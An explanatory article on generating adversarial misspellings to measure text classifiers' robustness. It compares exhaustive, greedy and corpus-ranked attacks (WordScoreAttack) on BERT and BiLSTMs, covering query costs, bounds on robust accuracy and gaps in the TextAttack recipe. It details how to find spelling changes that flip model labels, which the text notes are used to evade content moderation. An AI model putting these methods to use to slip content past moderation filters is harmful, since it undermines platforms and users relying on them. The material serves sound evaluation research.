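# Cheap and exhaustive generation of adversarial misspellings in robustness evaluation

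## What a misspelling test measures and why its cost grows

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to a category, such as spam or legitimate mail, or a favourable or hostile review. Most classifiers are now neural networks, and a misspelling that a human reader passes over can change their answer. An adversarial misspelling is a small spelling change that someone chose because it makes a model answer wrongly while a human still reads the text correctly. Spammers have used such changes for years. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) describes writers who disguise words in the same way to get past automatic content moderation.

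Evaluators use misspellings to measure a model's robustness. They take texts that the model classifies correctly, search for a misspelling of each one that makes the model misclassify it, and report how many texts the model still classifies correctly. Trying every permitted misspelling gives an accurate answer but requires many calls to the model. *MockingBERT* (Jezabek and Singh, 2022) needed an average of 1,574 calls per film review, with only one edit permitted per review. Approximate searches need far fewer calls but miss some of the failures.

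### One changed letter

A sentiment classifier labels reviews as positive or negative. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) gives the example of a film review that reads "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness", which the classifier labels positive. Swapping two neighbouring letters, so that "beautiful" becomes "beuatiful", changes the label to negative. So does dropping the "o" from "downbeat" instead.

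The victim model is the model whose robustness is being tested. A text's perturbation set contains every altered version that the evaluation's rules allow. Pruthi and colleagues allow swapping two adjacent letters, deleting a letter, inserting a letter, and replacing a letter with one of its neighbours on a QWERTY keyboard. These edits apply only to the inside of a word, because psycholinguistic studies suggest that people can read words with jumbled interiors as long as the first and last letters stay in place. The rules exclude words shorter than four letters and stopwords (common function words such as "and"). The researchers had people judge the sentiment of 50 attacked reviews that the model got wrong and 50 unchanged ones. People judged it correctly in 48 of the attacked reviews and 49 of the unchanged ones. The sample is small, but it gives some reason to think that people still read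 correctly the texts these rules allow.

A query is one call to the victim model on one text. *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages* (2020) sets out the usual division between black-box attacks, which have access only to the model's outputs, and white-box attacks, which also have access to its parameters and gradients (numbers that indicate how the output would shift if the input changed slightly). In a black-box attack, the model may return a probability for each label or only the label. If an edit lowers the model's confidence from 99 to 70 per cent, it has failed, but an attacker who sees the probabilities learns where to look next. An attacker who sees only labels can't distinguish this edit from any other failed one. *SEP-Attack* (2026) notes that both kinds of black-box attack still need large numbers of queries.

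Jezabek and Singh use only black-box attacks because a deployed model is typically available only through an interface that accepts text and returns an answer. The operator may also limit the number of calls, so they set a query budget, which is the maximum number of queries an attack may make for one text.

### Robust accuracy

Ordinary accuracy is the share of texts that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every alteration in the perturbation set. Pruthi and colleagues write it as an average of minimums, and Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, use the same formula:

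$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{rob}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\min_{x'\in B(x)}\mathbf{1}[f(x')=y]\right]$$

Here *f* is the victim model, *x* a text, *y* its true label and *B(x)* the perturbation set, which normally includes the unaltered text. The term **1**[…] is 1 when the model's answer is correct and 0 when it is wrong. The minimum over *B(x)* is 1 if the model is right on every version of the text and 0 otherwise, and 𝔼 is the average over texts.

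This standard is harsh because a model that copes with 999 out of 1,000 misspellings of a review still scores zero on that review. Random typos would hardly ever expose the weakness, so random testing is a poor substitute for search. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the extreme case of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of catching a failure.

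Definitions of robustness differ in whether they use the true label and in which changes they count as one edit. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, call a model *k*-robust at a text if its answer stays the same on every text within edit distance *k*. Edit distance is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. Their condition leaves out the true label, so a model that calls every review positive is *k*-robust everywhere, whereas its robust accuracy is only the share of reviews that are positive. Swapping two different letters takes two edits under this definition, so "beuatiful" lies outside the distance-one set around "beautiful". Pruthi and colleagues count a swap as one edit, as do Jones and colleagues, who call their set "edit distance one".

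Papers often also report an attack success rate, the share of initially correct answers that an attack turns wrong. In Jezabek and Singh's exhaustive run, accuracy fell from 89.6 to 66.8 per cent, and dividing the drop of 22.8 points by 89.6 gives their success rate of 25.45 per cent. *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) instead defines the rate as wrong predictions divided by all adversarial examples. By that definition, the success rate for the same run is 33.2 per cent if every test text contributes one example, including those the model got wrong before the attack.

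### Why an incomplete search overstates robustness

Accuracy under attack is the share of texts that the model still classifies correctly after a particular attack has run. Suppose the attack queries only part of the perturbation set, and call that part *Q(x)*. If the model fails somewhere in *Q(x)*, it fails somewhere in *B(x)*, since one lies inside the other. The converse does not hold: there may be failures in *B(x)* that the attack never reached. So the minimum over the part is at least as large as the minimum over the whole. This is true of each text separately, and averaging preserves the order:

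robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack ≤ ordinary accuracy

Any attack that does not try every alteration in the allowed set gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and Jones and colleagues warn that this bound may be loose. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 reviews right, and an attack makes it get 30 of those wrong. Accuracy under attack is 60 per cent, but robust accuracy could be anywhere from zero to 60 per cent. Raising the lower bound requires a certificate, a proof that no alteration in the set changes the model's answer on a given text.

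The 30 broken reviews and the 60 survivors are therefore different kinds of evidence. A misspelling that flips the answer proves a failure that anyone with access to the model can reproduce. If a search finds no such misspelling, either the model is robust on that input or the attack is too weak, as Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. They planted failures in modified copies of 13 defended image classifiers and checked whether the original evaluations could find them. Eleven of the 13 evaluations failed this test. There is no obvious reason to expect weak searches to be rarer in text.

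A model can appear robust merely because the attack ran out of queries. *Learning to Attack* (2020) reports quite low success rates for all the attacks it compares when they are limited to very few queries.

### Counting the candidates

The obvious remedy is to try every misspelling, which is easy for one word. If the first and last letters of "beautiful" stay fixed, the seven letters between them allow 6 swaps of neighbouring letters and 7 deletions. Any of 26 letters can be inserted into each of the eight gaps between the word's letters, which gives 208 insertions. The total is 221 candidates, not counting keyboard slips.

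This count and the totals below are hand calculations and do not come from a paper. The same reasoning gives 28*n* − 31 candidates for a word of *n* letters. The rules allow edits to five words in the review about downbeat darkness, which gives 1,021 single edits. A text with ten words the length of "beautiful" has 2,210.

Testing every variant of a text is feasible when only one word changes, but the number of variants grows rapidly when several words may change at once. If a text has *W* editable words with *T* candidates each, there are $\binom{W}{m}T^m$ ways to alter exactly *m* of them. For ten words with 221 candidates each, at an assumed 1,000 queries per second, the time needed per text is as follows.

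| Words altered | Candidates | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,210 | 2 seconds |
| 2 | 2,197,845 | 37 minutes |
| 3 | about 1.3 billion | 15 days |
| Any number from 1 to 10 | about 2.9 × 10²³ | 9 trillion years |

The last row adds up the counts for every value of *m*, which simplifies to (*T* + 1)^*W* − 1. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) gives the same expression for attacks that replace words with synonyms. The growth comes from combining independent choices, so it matters little whether they are typos or synonyms.

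These figures overcount slightly, because different edits can produce the same spelling. Inserting an "e" before or after the "e" of "beautiful" gives "beeautiful" both times. The 221 edits yield 214 distinct spellings. Larger sets are hard to count exactly, so Abad Rocamora and colleagues give bounds instead. Their upper bound for a single edit in a text of length |*S*| is (|Γ| + 1)(2|*S*| + 1), where |Γ| is the size of the alphabet. The longest news items in their data have 844 characters, which allows up to 45,603 candidates with an alphabet of only 26 letters. The number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of edits, *k*, and they conclude that evaluating every text in the set is infeasible.

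Jones and colleagues count each spelling once. Their looser rules allow an interior letter to become any other letter and every word in the text to change. The four-word sentence "the movie was miserable" then has 431,842,320 versions. A hand count gives the same total, since the words have 78, 182, 78 and 390 permitted spellings, counting the correct one, and the total is their product. For the short film reviews of SST-2, a standard sentiment test set, Jones and colleagues put the average at 5 million versions if at most two words may change and 10⁹⁷ if all of them may.

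The number of distinct inputs these versions produce depends on the victim model. Pruthi and colleagues observe that a model with a fixed vocabulary of whole words replaces most misspellings with a single "unknown" marker, so hundreds of candidates become the same input. Models that read characters or word fragments get a distinct input from each. BERT, the 2018 language model used as the victim in much of this literature, reads word fragments, so an evaluator who tests it cannot count on having fewer distinct inputs to check.

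For two or more edits, Pruthi and colleagues therefore use greedy search, which fixes the best single edit found so far and then looks for the next. On the ten-word text, this takes 2,210 queries for the first edit and 1,989 for the second (nine remaining words with 221 candidates each), or 4,199 instead of 2.2 million. However, the search tests only pairs that contain the best first edit. It will miss two misspellings that do little separately but change the answer together, so the resulting accuracy is again an upper bound.

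### Queries spent and failures found

Any two searches can be compared by the number of queries they use and the number of failures they find. Yoo and colleagues use the average number of queries as a proxy for running time, which makes the measure independent of hardware. For the same search, a count that includes repeated candidates will be higher than one that doesn't. TextAttack, an open-source library of attacks (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), stores the model's output for each text so that it doesn't have to query the model again when a candidate repeats.

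The comparison makes sense only if both searches use the same victim model, texts and perturbation set. Papers tend to break the last condition. Yoo and colleagues complain that researchers who propose a new search often change the permitted alterations too. Looser rules allow more candidates, which gives the search more chances to make the model fail, so a higher success rate may have nothing to do with the search itself.

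Morris and colleagues' results show why a lower score under one attack doesn't necessarily mean that the attack has a better search method. They break an attack down into a goal, a transformation that generates candidates, constraints that rule some of them out, and a search method. The transformation and the constraints together fix the perturbation set. One of their sentiment models, an LSTM (an older type of neural network), scores 77.30 per cent on clean text, 59.01 per cent under their version of Pruthi and colleagues' attack, and 23.46 per cent under another misspelling attack, DeepWordBug. The first attack caps the number of words that may change and sets a minimum word length, while DeepWordBug instead limits the edit distance of the whole text. The 36-point gap between the attacks therefore combines the effects of different rules and different search methods, which can't be separated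 using these figures.

Results from unequal sets support a conclusion only when one set contains the other. Every failure in the smaller set is then also a failure in the larger, so robust accuracy on the larger set is equal or lower. An attack on single edits therefore gives a valid upper bound on robust accuracy for a test that allows up to ten edits. A failure in the larger set does not imply one in the smaller, because a model that breaks under ten edits may withstand any one of them.

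## Exhaustive search over single-character edits

The most direct way to measure robust accuracy for one-letter misspellings is to try them all, as Pruthi and colleagues did in 2019. They wanted a worst-case score that did not depend on an attacker's ingenuity. A real attacker may get only a few queries, and faster attacks search for a permitted misspelling that the model gets wrong without trying every one.

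### Trying every edit

The one-character attack handles a text in three steps:

1. List every swap, deletion, insertion and keyboard slip that the rules allow, leaving out stopwords and words of fewer than four letters.
2. Put one altered word back into the otherwise unchanged text and query the model.
3. Stop if the answer is wrong. Otherwise take the next altered word, until none is left.

The length rule excludes some words that are important in film reviews, such as "bad" and "fun". A four-letter word allows only one swap, between its two inner letters, and in "good" that swap changes nothing. The score covers only this set of misspellings, so a model that does well on it may still fail on others, such as "bda".

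The earlier count of 221 edits for "beautiful" left out keyboard slips, whose number depends on which keys count as neighbours. In the keyboard map of the attack library TextAttack, "e" has five neighbours and "f" has seven, and the word's inner letters allow 37 replacements in total. Including these gives 258 single edits, four fifths of which are insertions.

Stopping at the first success saves queries only on texts where the model fails, so a robust model takes more queries to evaluate than a fragile one. If *s* of *N* candidates fool the model and the search tries them in random order, it needs (*N* + 1)/(*s* + 1) queries on average to find one. A text with ten words like "beautiful" has 2,580 candidates. If twenty of them fool the model, the search finds one after about 123 queries on average. If only one does, it takes about 1,290, and if none does, the search makes all 2,580 queries.

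### Adding a second edit

When no single edit changes the answer, the two-character attack greedily keeps the edit that left the model least confident and then tries edits to the other words. This requires a model that returns probabilities, whereas the one-character attack needs only labels.

With *W* editable words, *T* candidates per word and *m* edits, the greedy search makes at most

$$\sum_{j=0}^{m-1}(W-j)\,T \;=\; T\left(mW-\frac{m(m-1)}{2}\right)$$

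queries. For a fixed number of edits, this grows in proportion to the length of the text. Pruthi and colleagues write the cost as *O*(*l*) for a sentence of length *l*, against *O*(*lᵐ*) for trying every combination of *m* edits. With 258 candidates per word, going from ten editable words to twenty raises the greedy cost of two edits from 4,902 queries to 10,062, or roughly double. The number of two-word combinations goes from 3.0 million to 12.6 million, which is more than four times as many.

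The greedy search can miss a pair of edits that would change the model's prediction. Suppose a model is 95 per cent confident that a review is positive. Misspelling "triumph" lowers this to 70 per cent, while misspelling "beautiful" or "relentless" alone lowers it only to 90. The greedy search keeps the misspelled "triumph" and tries adding a second edit. If none takes the confidence below 50 per cent, the search ends and the review counts as a survivor. Misspelling "beautiful" and "relentless" together might have lowered the confidence to 30 per cent, but the search never tries that pair.

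The two-edit score is therefore an upper bound, as Pruthi and colleagues point out, while the one-edit score is exact for the misspellings the rules allow. The two-character attack also never edits the same word twice, so its score is little evidence of how a model handles words with two typos.

### Results from 2019

The main test used short film reviews from SST, labelled positive or negative. The attacked models were BERT, which was then the strongest model on several standard benchmarks, and three BiLSTMs, which are LSTMs that process text in both directions. One BiLSTM took whole words as input, one took single characters, and one took both. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with all four edit types allowed.

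| Model | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (word fragments) | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| BiLSTM (words and characters) | 80.5 | 56.6 | 35.6 |
| BiLSTM (words) | 79.2 | 58.6 | 40.2 |
| BiLSTM (characters) | 70.3 | 32.6 | 14.0 |

A single edit made BERT misclassify about half of the reviews it had classified correctly. BERT was ten points ahead of every other model on clean text but fell more than ten points behind two of them under attack. Its accuracy of 24.6 per cent is well below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing, although the paper describes the damage as comparable to guessing.

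The second test used the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus (MRPC), where the task is to classify whether two sentences have the same meaning. On 200 pairs, BERT's accuracy fell from 89 per cent to 60 per cent with one edit and 31 per cent with two. The sampling error on the 60 per cent figure is about seven points either way.

Pruthi and colleagues do not say how many film reviews they attacked, but their scores give some indication. For the four models in the table, all sixteen scores under insertions alone and under all edit types together are multiples of 0.2. About half of the scores under swaps and deletions are not. The most likely explanation is that the two attacks with the most candidates ran on a sample of 500 reviews and the other two on more. If so, the 45.8 per cent has a margin of error of about four points either way. That is small compared with the fall of 44.5 points,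 but it would matter when comparing two similar models.

These results date from 2019 and come from small models trained for one task, but they are still useful for understanding the attack, particularly which edits harm performance.

### Why insertions do the most damage

With a single edit of one type, BERT's accuracy fell to 64.1 per cent under swaps, 59.2 under deletions, 54.3 under keyboard slips and 46.2 under insertions. Accuracy fell further for the edit types that give more candidates for "beautiful", which has 6 for swaps, 7 for deletions, 37 for keyboard slips and 208 for insertions. The full attack, which allows all four types, lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points more than insertions alone, a difference of two reviews in a sample of 500.

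Extra candidates help an attacker only if the model receives them as different inputs. A word-only model replaces nearly all 208 insertions into "beautiful" with the same "unknown" marker, so they amount to a single attack, deleting the word. The exceptions are misspellings that match another word in the model's vocabulary.

According to Jezabek and Singh, BERT usually represents a common word as a single token and an unfamiliar one as a sequence of fragments. They add that the fragments of a misspelled word may be unrelated to the original. BERT therefore doesn't need a catch-all marker for misspelled words, and each new spelling can produce a new sequence. An attacker who fails with one insertion thus has a real chance with the next.

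Pruthi and colleagues measured the difference by altering one random word per sentence in every permitted way and counting how many distinct inputs reached the classifier. A word-recognition model, the paper's proposed defence, corrected the text first, so the figures understate the variety that an undefended model receives. When the defence left unrecognised words unchanged, 19.2 per cent of insertions produced distinct inputs for models that process characters or word fragments, compared with 0.8 per cent for word-only models.

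The accuracy figures fit this account. If insertions hurt accuracy because they supply more distinct inputs, the type of edit should matter much less to a word-only model. The word-only BiLSTM's accuracy after one edit ranged from 60.0 per cent under insertions to 64.3 per cent under swaps, a spread of about four points, while the character-only BiLSTM's ranged from 33.8 to 53.6 per cent, a spread of about twenty. The two models share an architecture, so comparing them is fairer than comparing either with BERT. The character-only model was weaker to begin with, which may have made it easier to fool, but general weakness would not explain why it was so much more sensitive to the type of edit.

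However, an attack that could do little more than blank out one word still made the word-only model misclassify 26 per cent of the reviews it had originally classified correctly.

### Whether people can still read the result

An exhaustive search also tries edits that change the meaning. For example, replacing the "o" in "loved" with the letter to its left on the keyboard gives "lived", and if the model changes its answer, the new answer may be correct for the new text. The search cannot distinguish such cases from true failures, and it stops at whichever it finds first.

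The human check of the film reviews suggests that this is uncommon, since 48 of the 50 attacked reviews kept their sentiment, one fewer than among the unchanged ones. With only 50 reviews, the true share could plausibly be as low as 86 or 87 per cent. But even if 13.5 per cent of BERT's one-edit failures on SST were invalid, discarding them would raise its accuracy only from 45.8 to about 52 per cent, so the conclusion that changing one letter can do great damage would still hold.

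The paraphrase results have weaker support, because the human check covered only reviews. Pruthi and colleagues chose the paraphrase task on the assumption that one or two character edits do not change the right answer. But the corpus contains many names, and inserting one letter turns "Moran" into "Morgan". If only one sentence of a pair changes this way, a reader could reasonably decide that the two are about different people. Some of the fall from 89 to 31 per cent may come from such pairs, and no published check shows how many there are.

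### The library version samples the insertions

TextAttack includes a ready-made recipe for this attack. The recipe combines the same four edit types with the same exclusions, and allows one edit by default. Jezabek and Singh used TextAttack for their "exhaustive" comparison.

The source code shows that the recipe is not exhaustive. TextAttack's *Word Swap by Neighboring Character Swap* and *Word Swap by Random Character Deletion* try every inner position. *Word Swap by Random Character Insertion* tries only one random letter in each gap it visits, while a full search would try all 26. With the recipe's settings, it also skips the gap just before the last letter. The difference for "beautiful" is as follows.

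| Edit type | Permitted | Tried by the library |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | 6 | 6 |
| Deletion | 7 | 7 |
| Keyboard slip | 37 | 37 |
| Insertion | 208 | 7 |
| Total | 258 | 57 |

The recipe turns off an option called "random_one", which makes the module return one option per position, with a randomly chosen letter, rather than "all possible options" as its documentation states. The module is also labeled deterministic in this mode, although two runs with different random seeds can try different misspellings and get different scores.

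So the library leaves out about 97 per cent of the insertions into this word, and insertions were the most damaging edits in the 2019 results. But the recipe still tries every keyboard slip. In the 2019 tests, keyboard slips alone reduced BERT's accuracy to 54.3 per cent, and the full set of edits reduced it to 45.8 per cent. If the library used the same keyboard map as those tests, its result on that model and those reviews would have been between these two figures, overstating robust accuracy by at most 8.5 points.

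No such limit is available for the film reviews Jezabek and Singh used, which are longer and come from another collection. Assuming they ran the recipe as written in the source code, the 66.8 per cent accuracy they report is an upper bound on robust accuracy even for single edits. Any approximate attack they compare with it will then look closer to a complete search than it is.

Their query count is too low for the same reason. A six-letter word whose inner letters have five neighbouring keys each has 157 permitted edits, of which the library tries 31. If that ratio is typical, covering every insertion would have taken around 8,000 queries per review instead of the 1,574 they report.

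A second departure from the paper has the opposite effect on the query count. The recipe uses TextAttack's beam search with a beam of one, which keeps only the best candidate for the next round. It scores every candidate in a round before checking whether any succeeded, so a review misclassified after the first misspelling tried takes as many queries as an equally long review that survives them all. Stopping at the first success, as the 2019 attack does, would have saved queries only on the quarter of correctly classified reviews where the attack succeeded, and could not have offset a fivefold increase in candidates.

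A small change restores the full search. The TextAttack documentation lists a setting for the letters that a module may insert. An evaluator can add 26 copies of the insertion module, each restricted to a different letter, so that no letter is left to chance. Turning off the option to skip the last character, for insertions only, restores the missing insertion position without allowing a letter after the end of the word. The library merges identical results, so "beautiful" would then have 251 distinct candidates, more than four times as many as the recipe tries now.

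## Choosing words from corpus statistics: WordScoreAttack

The exhaustive attack makes about as many queries for "cinema" as for "superb", although misspelling "superb" is much more likely to change a model's classification of a review. Jezabek and Singh designed WordScoreAttack to avoid this waste. It starts with the words most typical of the label the model gave the text and tries only a few random misspellings of each. They intended it for testing models and for producing misspelt examples on which to train more robust ones.

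### Scoring words by their counts

A word's score compares how often it occurs in texts of each category. For reviews labelled positive or negative, the formula is

$$\mathrm{score}(w)=\log\frac{P(w\mid\mathrm{pos})}{P(w\mid\mathrm{neg})},\qquad P(w\mid c)=\frac{n_c(w)+1}{N_c+V}$$

Here *n_c(w)* is the number of times the word *w* occurs in reviews of category *c*, *N_c* is the total number of words in those reviews, and *V* is the number of distinct words in the vocabulary. Adding 1 to each count keeps the score finite when a word never occurs in one of the categories.

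Suppose "superb" occurs 300 times in the positive reviews and 50 times in the negative ones, and the two sets contain the same number of words. The denominators then cancel, and the score is log(301/51), or about 1.775 with natural logarithms. The table adds three more words, also with invented counts.

| Word | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| luminous | 6 | 0 | 1.946 |
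| superb | 300 | 50 | 1.775 |
| camera | 120 | 115 | 0.042 |
| tedious | 40 | 260 | −1.851 |

If the model labels a review positive, the attack starts with the highest-scoring word and works down. If the model labels it negative, the signs reverse and "tedious" comes first. For tasks with more than two categories, Jezabek and Singh compute a separate score for each category and treat all the others as a single category.

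Jezabek and Singh drop low-frequency words before scoring, but the paper gives no cut-off for "low-frequency". Without this step, "luminous" would rank ahead of "superb" on the weak evidence of six occurrences. They also drop stopwords, which include "not" on many standard lists, although "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

The score is the weight that a naive Bayes classifier, an old and simple kind of spam filter, would give the word. The classifier adds up the weights of the words in a text and ignores their order. WordScoreAttack therefore assumes that the victim model depends on roughly the same words as a classifier that only counts them. Jezabek and Singh present this assumption as a hypothesis.

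Ranking the words requires no queries to the victim model, because the scores come from the corpus alone. The evaluator counts the words in the corpus once and can reuse the scores for every review and every victim model. However, the evaluator needs labelled texts of the same kind as those under test.

Ranking words on the wrong kind of corpus can be worse than choosing them at random. In *Targeting the Most Important Words Across the Entire Corpus*, Marzban, Thomas and Crick (2021) also ranked words once for a whole corpus, using the weights of a small neural network trained on part of it. When they used a ranking from film reviews to choose which words to misspell in programming questions, the attack did less damage than misspelling words at random.

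### From ranked words to misspellings

For each text, the attack goes through these steps:

1. Rank the words of the text by their scores for the label that the model gave it.
2. Take the highest-ranked word, misspell it at random and query the model. Stop if the answer changes.
3. Otherwise try another random misspelling of the same word, up to a fixed number of tries.
4. If every try fails, keep the misspelling that left the model least confident of its original answer, and go on to the next word.
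5. Give up after a fixed number of words.

Inside each word, the attack makes at most one edit, which can insert a letter, delete a letter or swap two neighbouring letters. The attack can also split a word with a space or remove the space between two words, and the evaluator can switch these space edits off.

The query budget is the number of words multiplied by the number of tries per word. With 40 words and four tries each, the attack makes at most 160 queries per text, however long the text is.

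The attack keeps the most damaging try, the same greedy rule that Pruthi and colleagues use for their second edit, so it needs a model that returns probabilities. Words near the bottom of the ranking favour the other label, and misspelling "tedious" in a favourable review may make the model more confident that the review is favourable. The description does not specify what the attack does when all four tries have this effect. If it keeps the one that raises the model's confidence least, its later edits can undo some of the damage from its earlier ones.

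Jezabek and Singh also built a "forgetful" mode, which restores each word before moving to the next, so the altered text never contains more than one misspelling, as in the exhaustive attack. Because this mode doesn't require choosing which try to keep, in principle it would also work against a model that returns only labels.

### Comparing the attacks on film reviews

Jezabek and Singh used both modes to attack BERT on 500 reviews from IMDb, a large collection of film reviews. They set a limit of 40 words and four tries per word, and compared the results with those of the exhaustive attack.

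| | Exhaustive | Forgetful mode | Normal mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspellings allowed per review | 1 | 1 | up to 40 |
| Accuracy before the attack | 89.6% | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| Accuracy under attack | 66.8% | 72.6% | 26.6% |
| Attack success rate | 25.45% | 18% | 70% |
| Average queries | 1,574 | 133 | 83 |

The paper's table gives the forgetful mode a success rate of 18 per cent and a final accuracy of 72.6 per cent, but its text gives 15 and 72.8. The two accuracies differ by one review in 500. The 15 per cent is probably the fall in percentage points (88 − 72.8 = 15.2), not divided by the original accuracy. Dividing gives about 17 or 18 per cent, so the table's figure is the one to compare with 25.45.

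Only the forgetful mode can be compared with the exhaustive attack as a search, because both make a single edit. If each run covered 500 reviews, the exhaustive attack made the model misclassify 114 of the 448 reviews it had originally classified correctly, and the forgetful mode did so for 77 of 440. The forgetful mode therefore found about two thirds as many failures with about a twelfth of the queries, using around 760 queries per failure compared with around 6,200 for the exhaustive attack.

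This trade-off is excellent for an evaluator who wants examples of failures, but the resulting estimate of the model's robust accuracy is nearly six points higher than the exhaustive run's, which was already an upper bound.

The two-thirds figure is rough. The starting accuracies differ by 1.6 points, which the paper does not explain, so the runs probably used different reviews, text preparation or copies of the model. Even if they didn't, the samples are small enough that the true ratio could be anywhere from about a half to nine tenths.

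### How far the permitted edits differ

The two attacks also search different sets of misspellings. The table is based on the assumption that Jezabek and Singh ran the TextAttack recipe for the exhaustive attack unchanged.

| | Exhaustive run | WordScoreAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps and deletions | all | random sample |
| Insertions | one random letter in most gaps | random sample |
| Keyboard slips | all | none |
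| Adding or removing spaces | none | optional |
| Words left alone | stopwords and words under four letters | stopwords and low-frequency words |

WordScoreAttack does not make keyboard slips, which are 37 of the 57 candidates that the library tries for "beautiful", so it cannot make most of the edits in the exhaustive run. But it can make some edits that the exhaustive run cannot, because it can insert any letter and has no stated minimum word length, which lets it misspell "bad" and "fun". The 77 broken reviews may therefore include some that the exhaustive run would have missed, and the forgetful mode may have found fewer than two thirds of the failures that the exhaustive run found.

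Jezabek and Singh do not state whether the forgetful mode used space edits in this comparison, but their other results suggest that space edits would have made little difference. They attacked BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of the same design, on five classification tasks, with and without space edits, at a budget of ten words and four tries. Allowing space edits lowered the accuracy of the undefended models in eight of the ten cases, and accuracy fell by 0.9 points on average across all ten. On the IMDb reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 60.6 to 58.6 per cent.

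In the other two cases, RoBERTa's accuracy rose when space edits were allowed, from 68.4 to 69.6 per cent on IMDb and from 76 to 78 per cent on one set of Yelp reviews. True robust accuracy cannot rise when the rules allow more misspellings, so the attack must have found fewer failures. It tries edits at random, and each try used for a space edit leaves one fewer for letter edits. Differences of a point or two between runs of this attack are therefore weak evidence about the models.

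### Failures that four random tries miss

Suppose that 5 per cent of the misspellings of one word would change the model's answer, and that no other word in the review matters. Each random try then has a 95 per cent chance of failing. Four tries all fail with probability 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent, so the attack finds the failure about 19 per cent of the time. The general formula for *r* tries is

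$$P(\text{found})=1-(1-p)^r$$

where *p* is the chance that one random try changes the answer.

| Chance per try | Found within four tries | Tries needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 230 |
| 5% | 19% | 45 |
| 20% | 59% | 11 |
| 50% | 94% | 4 |

Four tries are enough when almost any misspelling of a word causes the model to misread it, but far too few when only one or two misspellings do.

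A review with several vulnerable words gives the attack more chances. If five words each have a 5 per cent chance per try, the forgetful mode makes 20 useful tries and succeeds 64 per cent of the time. That is close to the two thirds in the experiment, which suggests that many of the reviews BERT got wrong had several vulnerable words, or one very vulnerable one. Most of the reviews that the attack misses are ones where the model is nearly robust. A test that uses little compute is therefore least reliable for a good model, whose remaining failures are rare and specific.

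The attack evidently chooses the type of edit first and the position afterwards. "Beautiful" has 221 possible letter edits under the attack's rules, and 208 of them are insertions, so if the attack drew from all of them equally, nearly every misspelling would be an insertion. Jezabek and Singh print two attacked reviews containing 13 misspellings, and only two of these are insertions. Five are swaps, such as "mastreful" for "masterful", five are space edits, such as "cin ema" for "cinema", and one is a deletion.

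When the three types of edit are equally likely, any particular insertion into "beautiful" comes up on average once in 624 tries, compared with once in 221 if every letter edit were equally likely. A failure that depends on inserting a specific letter in a specific place is therefore very hard to find. The attack may also try the same spelling of a short word several times, since a word like "hall" has only one possible swap, and the paper does not mention any check for repeats.

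### Failures that the ranking misses

The corpus ranking determines which words the attack reaches before its budget runs out. If the attack reaches 40 words, the ranking probably excludes few, because the reviews are short. Jezabek and Singh cut each review to the 128 word fragments that their model takes as input, and the two printed reviews have about 110 words each. The exhaustive run's 1,574 queries are consistent with this length, since at about 31 candidates per word they would cover about 50 words. The attack would make four tries on each of 40 of those 50 words, whatever the order.

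So most of the saving in the one-edit comparison comes from trying few misspellings per word. An attack that took the words in random order might have found nearly as many failures, though it would have found them later. Jezabek and Singh did not run that control, so we can't tell from their results how much the word scores contribute.

When the attack tries only ten words, the ranking matters much more, because about four fifths of the editable words are left untried. A word can be important to the model without being typical of either label in the corpus. In the review "I expected far more from this director", the word "expected" may express most of the complaint, but it also occurs in plenty of favourable reviews, so its score is near zero. A rare word such as "risible" could decide how both a reader and BERT classify a review, but it may have no score.

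The first printed review, which praises a martial-arts film, gives some idea of how the attack ranks words. The attack misspelled "definitely", "masterful", "superb", "James", "love" and "role", but not "good" or "worth", although both express approval. "James" presumably ranks high because films with a James in them happened to get good reviews in the corpus. Misspelling it may not affect a model that has learned to ignore names.

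Marzban and colleagues provide some evidence that a corpus-wide ranking is still good enough when it comes from the right kind of text. They compared their ranking with one computed separately for each text, in the style of DeepWordBug. In each case they misspelled the top 10, 20 or 40 words by swapping two neighbouring letters in the middle of the word. On film reviews, the per-text rankings lowered accuracy more, but by less than one point on average. On programming questions with 20 possible tags, the corpus-wide ranking lowered it by 4.6 points more. The corpus-wide ranking was also faster, taking 164 seconds for 40,000 texts, compared with 6,323 seconds for the per-text rankings.

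Their victim models replaced misspelt words with an "unknown" marker, so the comparison tested almost only the choice of words. The choice of misspelling also matters against BERT, but WordScoreAttack makes that choice at random.

An attacker could also use past results to choose the misspellings. Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, do this for attacks that replace whole words with synonyms. They first attack a large number of reviews and record which replacements changed the model's answer. They use these records to build two dictionaries of scored replacements, one for positive texts and one for negative. The attack then applies the highest-scoring replacements first when given a new text. They report a success rate of 99.70 per cent with an average of 27.49 queries.

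That average excludes the attacks needed to build the dictionaries, which query either the victim model or a similar one. Enhos and colleagues treat building them as a one-time step. The success rate also doesn't measure how well misspellings would work, because synonyms allow different changes. But the method could also be applied to misspellings. An evaluator could record which misspellings of "superb" had changed the model's answer in earlier reviews and try those before random ones. It is unclear whether they would work again in a new review, since a misspelling's effect may depend on the words around it.

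### How the score depends on the budget

The normal mode did the most damage with the fewest queries, but this doesn't make it a better search, because it may misspell up to 40 words in a review while the other two modes may misspell only one. The looser limit also explains its low query count, because the attack stops as soon as it succeeds, and it succeeds more often and sooner when it may misspell more words.

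Jezabek and Singh acknowledge the difference, writing that the method reaches a success rate similar to the exhaustive attack's with a fraction of the computation, "at the expense of possibly perturbing more words within a sentence".

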